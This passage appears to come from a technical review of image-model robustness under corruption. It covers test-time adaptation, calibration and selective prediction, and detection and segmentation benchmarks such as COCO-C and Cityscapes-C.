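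For each batch, TENT computes new means and variances, makes its predictions, and then changes every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the average entropy of those predictions. The change takes effect from the next batch. The $\gamma$ and $\beta$ values make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee correct answers. Given a single image, the network could minimize entropy by putting all its probability on the category it already favours, which is why TENT shares each update across a batch. Even then, a network that puts all its probability on "teapot" for every image has zero entropy, and it would also score perfectly on perturbation robustness because its answer never changes.

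Pseudo-labelling is a closely related approach in which the network treats its own top prediction as the correct label and trains on it. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, studied both under the name self-learning. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and the usual training cost, $-\log p$, punishes the network heavily for giving its label a low probability $p$. They replaced it with

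$$\ell=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\leq 1,$$

whose gradient is the usual one multiplied by $p^{\,q}$. If $q$ is 0.8, a label with probability 0.9 keeps 92% of its usual influence and one with probability 0.1 keeps 16%. Doubtful labels therefore do less damage. They call this robust pseudo-labelling (RPL).

The table gives the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained only on clean ImageNet. EATA is a version of TENT that skips uncertain and repetitive images and penalises large changes to important weights.

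| Adaptation | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| New statistics, 8 images at a time | 65.0 |
| New statistics, all images of a corruption and severity | 62.2 |
| TENT | 53.5 |
| Entropy minimisation, with tuned settings | 51.6 |
| EATA | 51.2 |
| RPL | 50.5 |

RPL brings a plain ResNet-50 slightly below the 51.3 of the best augmentation combination, without retraining. Combining the two approaches lowers the error further. RPL took the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 41.7, and Google's Noisy Student network from 28.3 to 22.0.

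These figures come from favourable conditions. Rusak and colleagues adapted to each corruption separately, and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the images on the four validation corruptions. With too many passes, both entropy minimisation and RPL collapsed. TENT's average error was 44.0% when it predicted each batch as it arrived, and 42.3% when it adapted to all the images before making its final predictions. The 53.5 in the table corresponds to the second procedure, which a camera that must answer immediately can't use.

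Adapting to one condition can also reduce accuracy in another. After RPL adapted the ResNet-50 to corruptions at severity 5, the network's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 74.2% to 69.8%, even with the statistics recomputed for clean images. A model adapted to fog in a moving car would need to readapt once the car left the fog.

### Batches that break the method

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) identifies three conditions that adaptation implicitly depends on: the images share one kind of change, they arrive in batches, and the batches contain an even mix of categories.

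Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed corruptions and severities, to test whether adaptation depends on the images in a batch sharing the same change. The ResNet-50's error was 61.1% without new batch-normalization statistics and 60.9% with them. Statistics averaged over fog, noise and blur match none of the three, so using them barely helps.

Small batches give unreliable means and variances. Without blending in the stored values, an adapted ResNet-50 needed batches of about eight images to beat the unadapted model on ImageNet-C. On clean photographs, replacing the stored values lowers accuracy unless the batches are large. Newer methods still have this limit. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends batches of at least 16 to 32 images, though its method gives reasonable results with four.

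An uneven mix of categories is harder to notice. If a batch contains 64 pictures of dogs, the batch mean includes whatever is typical of dogs, and the layer subtracts it. Such batches are common in video. *ADVMEM* (2025), for example, tests on batches of 64 consecutive frames that follow a single object.

Group normalization and layer normalization avoid the last two problems because they compute their statistics within each image. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation* and its follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), found that networks with these layers fail less often during adaptation. SAR, the method from this work, also searches for weights at which entropy stays low even if the weights change slightly, so one bad update does less harm.

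Networks with group normalization gain less from adaptation. In Rusak and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, entropy minimisation cut a small network's error from 25.8% to 13.1% with batch normalization, but only from 18.6% to 18.0% with group normalization, so the group-normalized network was better only before adaptation. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, group normalization gives an mCE of 72.4. This is better than batch normalization with stored statistics, but ten points worse than batch normalization with statistics recomputed on the corrupted images.

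Self-learning also requires a network whose predictions are already accurate enough to train on. Rusak and colleagues adapted the Noisy Student network to pictures in several styles. Its error on clip art fell from 45.0% to 37.9%, but its error on infographics rose from 77.9% to 94.3%.

### Collapse over long streams

A deployed system may adapt for weeks, but most early tests reset the model to its original weights for each corruption. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test adaptation without these resets. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Every image has two corruptions, one growing stronger while the other fades. Their strengths are balanced to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 roughly constant, at about 34% in the easy runs, 17% in the medium ones and 2% in the hard ones.

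The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent. The second column is for an older, shorter test that presents the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 one after another. CoTTA was designed for continual adaptation, and ETA is EATA without its penalty on changing the weights.

| Method | 15 corruptions in a row | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
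| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

TENT ends up far less accurate than a model that doesn't adapt. ETA does very well on the shorter test but falls to about 1% accuracy on the medium runs, so the shorter test's 750,000 images were too few to reveal the collapse. Recomputing the statistics for each batch never does worse than the baseline, because errors can't accumulate from one batch to the next.

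RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 batches. This change alone raises accuracy on the medium runs from 1.1% to 38.9%, higher than any of the more elaborate methods. Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly and then loses accuracy slowly. On the validation corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, a fifth of the interval between resets. Press and colleagues chose the interval on those same corruptions, where any interval from 500 to 2,000 batches gave nearly the same result.

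They also looked for the cause of collapse in a toy network with one batch normalization layer and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, entropy minimisation either settled at high accuracy or improved at first and then collapsed. The weights kept growing in both the toy network and the real one, but the growth became dramatic only after accuracy had fallen, so it can't be used to predict collapse.

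Resets limit the damage, but adaptation between resets may not help. On the hard runs, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% unadapted and 8.0% with RDumb. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that no single interval suits every case. Its alternative trains against a teacher network that never changes. This method performs comparably and has no reset interval to tune.

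The objection about intervals seems right. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which uses a different adaptation method, resetting at a fixed interval of 1,000 gave an average accuracy of only 7.7% on CCC, and an interval of 20,000 gave 35.9%. Resetting when the network appeared close to collapse gave 38.3%. This is 2.5 points better than the best fixed interval, with most of the gain on the hard runs, and finding that interval would take a long labelled test.

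### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, so they have no stored batch statistics to correct, and adaptation has to change learned weights instead. Rusak and colleagues lowered a small transformer's mCE from 62.3 to 51.8 by adapting only scales and shifts, and to 43.5 by adapting all its weights. For a ResNet-50, adapting all the weights does worse than adapting only the scales and shifts, so the choice of which weights to adapt should depend on the architecture.

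Stability doesn't always carry over between architectures either. EATA was the only method in the table above that learned continuously without collapsing, but with a ViT-B/16 it scored 38.5% on the medium CCC runs, below the unadapted network's 42.0% and RDumb's 50.2%. *BoTTA* (2025), which tested adaptation on small devices, similarly found that accuracy rose over successive batches for one network but fell for a vision transformer.

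More recent methods target the attention layers directly. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports 66.5% accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 61.3% for TENT and 62.0% for SAR. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) addresses the batch requirement by adapting a ViT-B/16 to ImageNet-C from single images.

Pretraining on web images already solves part of the problem that adaptation addresses. New normalization statistics left the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs almost unchanged (51.7 before, 51.6 after) and made the largest network of that family slightly worse. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already made the statistics similar for clean and corrupted images. RPL still lowered the smaller network's mCE to 40.9, so it could still benefit from adaptation, though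 not from new means and variances alone.

Adaptation also improves CLIP's accuracy, but it remains low on the hardest corruptions. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and the best one averages 50.4% accuracy with the large ViT-L/14 version. Better text descriptions of the categories also raised accuracy, but did not remove the need for adaptation.

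Adaptation also takes time, which accuracy tables don't show. *Tempora* (2026) sends batches at a fixed rate, which can be set to the fastest rate an unadapted network can handle. An adapting network then falls behind, so its accuracy on the batches it does process overstates how useful it is. *BoTTA* treats continuous adaptation on small devices as infeasible, so it adapts the network once on a limited set of images and keeps the result.

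### Why adapted scores need a separate ranking

Unlike an unadapted network, an adapted one has processed many other images with the same corruption at the same severity before it classifies an image. Ranking the two together would put a plain ResNet-50 with RPL (50.5) ahead of an unadapted ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs (51.7), even though the ResNeXt-101 is almost ten points better when both use RPL.

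Adaptation can reverse the ranking of training methods. In Schneider and colleagues' comparison, the noise-trained ANT has a lower mCE than AugMix without adaptation (63.4 against 65.3), but AugMix has the lower mCE with updated normalization statistics (51.0 against 53.6). The unadapted results are more relevant to a developer whose system sees isolated photographs from strangers' phones, and the adapted results to one who runs a fixed camera.

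Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting three scores for every model: without adaptation, with adaptation to eight images, and with adaptation to the full set. Leaderboards have only partly followed. HyperAI's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Imagenet C* lists adapted networks separately, and its scores of 62.2 and 50.5 for the ResNet-50 match the original papers. But it mixes results from eight images with results from 50,000 and from networks that trained on the test images. The 62.2 requires 50,000 images with the same corruption, while the 65.0 in the row above requires only eight.

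## Does a model's confidence fall when its accuracy does?

Augmentation, pretraining and adaptation all leave some corrupted images misclassified, so a deployed system also needs a way to tell which answers are doubtful. The usual signal is confidence, the probability that the network gives to its top category. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that sends low-confidence images to a physician. A car could fall back on radar when its camera's answer has low confidence. Either system would check a wrong answer given with 40% confidence, but not one given with 99%.

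This safeguard works only if confidence falls along with accuracy. On corrupted images it usually falls too little.

### Calibration and its measurement

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Formally, for every confidence $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{P}\left(f(x)=y\mid \text{confidence}=t\right)=t.$$

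The standard measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test images into $B$ bins by confidence, compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images $n_b$ out of the total $n$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

The table shows an invented network with two bins, tested on 100 clear photographs and 100 foggy ones.

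| Photographs | Confidence bin | Number | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Above 0.8 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Clear | Below 0.8 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Foggy | Above 0.8 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Foggy | Below 0.8 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05 on clear photographs and 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.22 on foggy ones. The network's average confidence falls in fog, from 81% to 68%, but its accuracy falls further, from 76% to 46%.

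The ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an overconfident network can have the same ECE as an underconfident one. A network that is right 46% of the time and gives every answer 46% confidence has an ECE of zero, although its confidence is useless for picking out mistakes. Comparisons between networks can also change with the number of bins. Among the ResNets that Minderer and colleagues tested, the more accurate networks had a higher or lower ECE depending on that number.

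### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that a very simple correction worked surprisingly well on most datasets. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$:

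$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top category gets a probability of 0.67 if $T=1$ and 0.51 if $T=2$. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The top category stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose $T$ on images held back from training, which are normally clean.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this correction still works on corrupted images. They used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and applied 16 corruptions at five severities to make 80 corrupted test sets for each dataset. They compared temperature scaling with several other methods, including an ensemble that averages the predicted probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper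 quartile of ECE across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: quarter / half / three quarters | ImageNet: quarter / half / three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as corruption severity rose, with every method tested. Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error on corrupted images, but by a smaller proportion where calibration was worst. On ImageNet, it cut the lowest of the three calibration errors by almost half and the highest by only a fifth. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects for the overconfidence the network shows on those images, but corruption adds more.

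Ensembles were much better calibrated on the harder test sets. A likely reason is that separately trained networks agree on clear pictures and disagree on degraded ones, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence on the degraded ones. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the result, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under moderate or strong corruption. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the storage and computation of one network, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

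### Do newer networks behave differently?

Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 networks from 16 families. On ImageNet-C, calibration generally worsened as the corruptions became more severe, but it worsened more slowly for vision transformers and for MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The difference remained after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under heavy corruption.

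They concluded that architecture matters a great deal, partly because the amount of pretraining seemed to matter little. After temperature scaling, one ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.0185 on clean images whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. People made the same kind of argument in the dispute over transformers and accuracy, and later results have weakened both arguments in a similar way.

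*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks (a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer networks were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-C, ECE rose with corruption severity for the older networks, as in 2019, but fell for the newer ones.

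Corruption lowered the newer networks' accuracy more than their confidence, which partly cancelled the underconfidence they started with. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on clean images, and 60% and 58% on corrupted ones. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because accuracy fell by 26 points and confidence by only 19, so a smaller gap doesn't mean that confidence tracks the damage perfectly. Still, Hekler and colleagues found that this drift towards overconfidence was smaller in the newer networks, so part of the improvement is real.

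The cancellation makes temperature scaling risky. For an underconfident network, the best $T$ on clean images is below 1, which raises confidence on every image, including corrupted ones on which the network was not underconfident. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no scaling. The 2019 warning about temperature scaling therefore still holds.

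Recalibration on clean images can avoid this failure. *TrustMix* (2026) proposes a method fitted only on clean images and tests it at severity 5, with a ResNet-152 and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The method had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, on every dataset and network, but other methods sometimes beat it on log-likelihood, which rewards a high probability for the right category.

### Outside ImageNet the old pattern returns

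Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on four medical datasets and applied 15 corruptions to one of them, a collection of skin photographs. On the corrupted photographs, the ECE rose with the error for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the good calibration on ImageNet-C came from the training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar images. Convolutional networks were also better calibrated than transformers on all four medical datasets, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues had found on ImageNet.

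Two benchmarks from 2026 show that current pretrained models can become overconfident. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tests medical image models. Google's MedGemma and MedSigLIP still separated the categories well in corrupted skin photographs, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.113 and 0.094, respectively. On chest X-rays, ECE rose by at most 0.038. Across 43 combinations of model and dataset, loss of calibration and loss of the ability to separate categories had a correlation of only 0.63, so measuring one is not a safe substitute for measuring the other.

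*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that almost every satellite-image model it tests is overconfident under corruption, and more so as severity grows. The paper links this to pretraining on satellite images, which it suggests may teach the network to produce nearly the same features for clean and corrupted images. A classifier built on those features can't detect that an image is degraded, so its confidence stays high when it is wrong. The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. If this explanation is right, stable embeddings can contribute to overconfidence, which a stability score doesn't measure.

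### Which training methods improve calibration?

Some training methods change confidence without changing accuracy much. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct category from 1 to $(1-\lambda)+\lambda/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories, and spreads the rest over the others. With $\lambda=0.05$ and 1,000 categories, the target is about 0.95. Entropy regularisation penalises the network for concentrating its probability on a few categories, which is the opposite of TENT's objective. Focal loss gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.

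Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared these methods on 420 networks and eight tasks. They used natural changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new region, so their results are only indirect evidence about noise and fog. Label smoothing and entropy regularisation together gave the lowest ECE on the changed images in seven of the eight tasks, and halved it on two of them. Neither method did as consistently well alone. The advantage mostly disappeared once they recalibrated the networks after training.

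The best recalibration method for single networks simply fitted the temperature on ordinary validation images plus a few texture photographs unrelated to the task. The textures have no right answer, so they presumably push the fitted temperature up. This improved calibration on the changed images but often worsened it on familiar ones, as did combining smoothing with entropy regularisation. All of these methods seem to work partly by lowering confidence everywhere, so corruption can reduce accuracy further before the model becomes overconfident. They therefore suit a system that mostly sees degraded images better than one that rarely does.

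Other methods improve accuracy as well as calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as DINOv2 and CLIP were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, with every recalibration method they tried. Ensembles of three networks were also better calibrated than single networks, so the 2019 finding about ensembles has held up. Scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on changed images than scaling the average. Averaging already lowers confidence, and a temperature fitted afterwards on clean images probably raises it again. Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to improve uncertainty estimates as well as accuracy.

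### Answering only above a threshold

Selective prediction means accepting only answers above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the invented network from the first table answers 60 of the 100 clear photographs and gets 10% of those wrong. In fog it answers only 40 but gets 30% of them wrong, three times the rate on clear photographs.

Recalibration could make the threshold stricter, but it can do little when confidence ranks images badly. Suppose a network is right on a share $a$ of images and answers only the share $c$ on which it is most confident. If its confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, its accuracy on the answered images would be 100% as long as $c\leq a$, and $a/c$ beyond that. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measured how far real networks fall short of this ideal. On clean CIFAR-100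 images, temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the shortfall almost unchanged, because it barely alters the order of the images. Ensembles reduced the shortfall most. On CIFAR-10-C the shortfall grew with severity, so declining to answer the least confident images became less effective as mistakes became more common.

Confidence still helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones in current networks. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) measures how often a randomly chosen correct answer from DINOv2 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On ImageNet-C, the figure was 84% for noise, 85% for blur, 86% for weather and 86% for digital corruptions. It was 73% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult.

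A more flexible system can return a short list of categories. Its threshold is set on clean images so that the list contains the right category for a chosen share of them, often 90%. If no category passes the threshold, the list is empty. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) applies such thresholds to ImageNet-C. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Corruption and severity | Images with an empty list (%) | Lists with the right category, all images (%) | Lists with the right category, non-empty lists only (%) |
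|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 6.3 | 84.1 | 90 |
| Brightness, 5 | 10.3 | 74.6 | 83 |
| Contrast, 3 | 17.1 | 60.0 | 72 |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 68 |
| Contrast, 5 | 75.7 | 5.3 | 22 |

The system returns an empty list for three quarters of the images at the strongest contrast setting, which is reasonable. But almost four in five of the non-empty lists lack the right category. An engineer who saw only the rising number of empty lists might think the safeguard was working.

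Another way to build the list is to add categories, most probable first, until their total probability passes a threshold. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tests this on CLIP-type classifiers with noise, JPEG compression and motion blur, aiming for lists that contain the right category 90% of the time. As severity rose from 1 to 5, the share of lists containing the right category fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for Google's SigLIP. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the lists grew to between 146 and 271 categories, too many to help a person, and SigLIP's contained the right one only 53% of the time.

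A developer may have to choose between a more accurate network and a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets, one with an error 8 points lower and the other with an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.009 lower. They assigned a penalty to each mistake and a smaller one to each image the system declined to classify. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the system declined more than 70% of its images. This result may not extend to heavy corruption, where the calibration gap between two systems can be much larger than 0.009. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted ImageNet, a single ResNet-50 had an ECE above 0.10 on half of the sets, while an ensemble stayed below 0.053 on three quarters of the sets.

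## How do driving detectors and segmentation models cope with corruption?

A car's vision system has to find every pedestrian in view, so a single label for the whole image isn't enough. Object detection and semantic segmentation come closer to what a car needs. Detection draws a box around each object and names it. Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel and is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), described earlier.

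The usual score for detection is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box of the same category by more than a threshold, often 50% intersection over union. Researchers rank a category's predicted boxes by confidence, from highest to lowest, and at each correct box they record the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. The average precision (AP) is essentially the average of these precisions over all the true objects, with a zero for each object the detector misses. Suppose there are three pedestrians, and the detector's three boxes are right, wrong and right in order of confidence. The precisions are 1 and 2/3, the missed pedestrian adds 0, and the AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.56. The mAP is the average AP over all categories.

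### Detectors on corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities to three detection datasets: PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. The corrupted versions are called PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, and they have the same training and validation rules as ImageNet-C.

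The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), which averages the detection score $P_{c,s}$ over all 75 combinations of corruption $c$ and severity $s$. The relative performance (rPC) divides it by the clean score:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

The table shows some of their results. The detector's backbone turns the image into features, and its head places and labels the boxes. The points-lost column is calculated from the published scores.

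| Test | Detector | Backbone | Clean | mPC | Points lost | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60 |
| COCO-C | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50 |
| COCO-C | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54 |
| COCO-C | Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57 |
| COCO-C | Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50 |
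| COCO-C | Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65 |
| Cityscapes-C | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33 |

Under corruption, the same detector keeps half of its score on COCO and a third on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes has many small objects. The 60% it keeps on PASCAL isn't directly comparable, because the PASCAL score requires only 50% overlap for a box to match, while the other two scores are averaged over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

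They conclude that robustness comes mainly from a better backbone, and that a better head can't recover what the backbone has lost. Comparing detectors with similar clean scores supports this. Cascade R-CNN, which has an improved head, and Faster R-CNN with a ResNeXt-101 backbone score within a point of each other on clean images, but Faster R-CNN leads by 3.3 points on corrupted ones. The drop from clean to corrupted scores seems to contradict the conclusion, since a detector loses about 18 points on COCO-C whichever backbone it uses. ImageNet-C scores have the same ambiguity. Hybrid Task Cascade is harder to interpret because it combines a strong backbone with a better head and extra training data.

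Michaelis's group also tried stylised training images, which had helped classifiers. They either replaced each photograph with a stylised copy or trained on both. Stylising an image doesn't move its bounding boxes, so the copies need no new labels. They report large gains in robustness for every corruption tested on all three datasets. rPC can exaggerate such gains. If a training method lowered a detector's clean score from 36 to 30 and left its mPC at 18, its rPC would rise from 50% to 60% even though its average score on corrupted images had not improved. This is presumably why they rank detectors by mPC.

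They also report that detectors that do better on the synthetic corruptions do better in rain, snow and fog. They trained the detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos, and tested them on rainy, snowy and night-time ones. The fog test is weaker evidence because it used Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog is also simulated, although it thickens with distance.

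### Segmentation of street scenes

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, used 19 corruptions. Most come from ImageNet-C, but they found those not realistic enough and added three kinds of their own: noise that is stronger in dark areas, as in a real camera; lens blur, generated with optical design software, that increases towards the edges of the image; and the barrel distortion of a wide lens, which they applied to the labels as well as the image.

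They modelled their corruption score on the CE, with $1-\mathrm{mIoU}$ in place of the error rate. For the noise corruptions, they used only the three mildest severities. The table gives mIoU in per cent on Cityscapes for models trained on clean images. The first four rows show the segmentation model DeepLabv3+ with different backbones. The average over the 19 corruptions is calculated from the published scores.

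| Model | Clean | Average of 19 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Camera-like noise | Lens blur | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 35.4 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 70.5 | 13.7 | 47.4 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 6.5 | 30.9 | 74.8 | 12.0 | 55.9 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 42.9 | 13.2 | 39.9 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 55.1 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 46.8 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 76.4 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
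| PSPNet | 78.8 | 37.2 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 76.9 | 8.4 | 34.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 41.7 | 5.5 | 29.7 | 80.3 | 12.4 | 67.9 |

Noise and snow severely degrade these models' performance. Even at mild and moderate strengths, Gaussian noise leaves the best segmentation model tested with an mIoU below 15%. The more realistic corruptions do less harm, and lens blur lowers most models' scores by only a point or two. Some of that difference may come from the chosen strengths, since nobody matched the strength of the camera-like noise to that of the Gaussian noise.

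Kamann and Rother found that, unlike in image classification, more accurate DeepLabv3+ models are usually more robust. That difference was probably never as sharp as early ImageNet-C results suggested, since the robustness of later classifiers also closely follows their clean accuracy. In segmentation, the relationship is weaker across different architectures. GSCNN has the highest clean score in the study but averages five points below the Xception-71 model on corrupted images, mostly because of noise.

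To find out which parts of DeepLabv3+ matter, they removed or exchanged one part at a time and retrained the model. Two parts made it more robust to many corruptions:

- **Atrous convolutions** have gaps between the filter's weights, so each filter covers a wider area.
- **The long-range link** passes detailed features from an early layer directly to a late one.

A third part, the Dense Prediction Cell, significantly lowered scores on corrupted images. It combines features at several scales, and an automated search chose its design to maximize the score on clean images, so the design plausibly overfit to clean data.

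*Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) applied the reasoning behind stylised training to segmentation by training models to rely more on shape. Later work on classifiers found that increasing shape bias doesn't reliably improve robustness, so any gain from the method may have another cause.

### Newer models and 3D corruptions

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers many designs that appeared after these two studies. It scores each model by its worst result instead of its average:

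$$\mathrm{GAM}_3=\min_{c\in C}P_{c,3},$$

where $P_{c,3}$ is the mIoU or mAP on corruption $c$ at severity 3. For segmentation, $C$ contains the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. For detection it also contains eight of the depth-based 3D Common Corruptions.

Models with transformer backbones were clearly more robust on both tasks, as the SegFormer paper, which introduced a transformer-based segmentation network, had argued earlier. One exception among the detectors was ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional backbone that did about as well as the transformers. This matches later results on classifiers, where modern convolutional networks caught up with transformers. The number of parameters mattered only moderately. InternImage was the most robust segmentation model but still lost a lot of accuracy.

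The detector results support the 2019 finding about backbones. DINO (unrelated to Meta's DINOv2), DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR use attention to find objects and have some of the highest scores on clean images. With a large Swin transformer as backbone, DINO and DDQ-DETR were also relatively robust. With a ResNet-50, all three had decent clean scores but did very badly on corrupted images.

Almost every detector failed nearly completely on three of the 3D corruptions: fog and two kinds of motion blur. This makes every $\mathrm{GAM}_3$ for detection very low, so the score hardly separates good detectors from bad ones. The researchers keep these corruptions in the score because they consider them very realistic. They also found that a detector's average on the 3D corruptions closely tracks its average on the ordinary ones, and suggest that most developers can skip the 3D tests, which take far more computation.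 That advice is reasonable for ranking detectors, but a developer who followed it would not learn that the chosen detector fails in 3D fog.

Robustness on one dataset was also a weak guide to robustness on another. Segmentation models' clean scores on Cityscapes correlated strongly with their clean scores on ADE20K, a dataset of general scenes, but their worst-case scores under corruption correlated only weakly. A model that tolerates corruption in general photographs may therefore not be the best choice for a street camera.

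### Faults missing from the benchmarks

All of these benchmarks take their corruptions from ImageNet-C. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sort image degradations by cause and by visible effect. The four causes are the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, and the system that stores or transmits the picture. The visible effects include noise, blur, colour changes and obstruction. Blur from a badly focused lens and blur from noise-reduction software may look alike, but they behave differently across the image.

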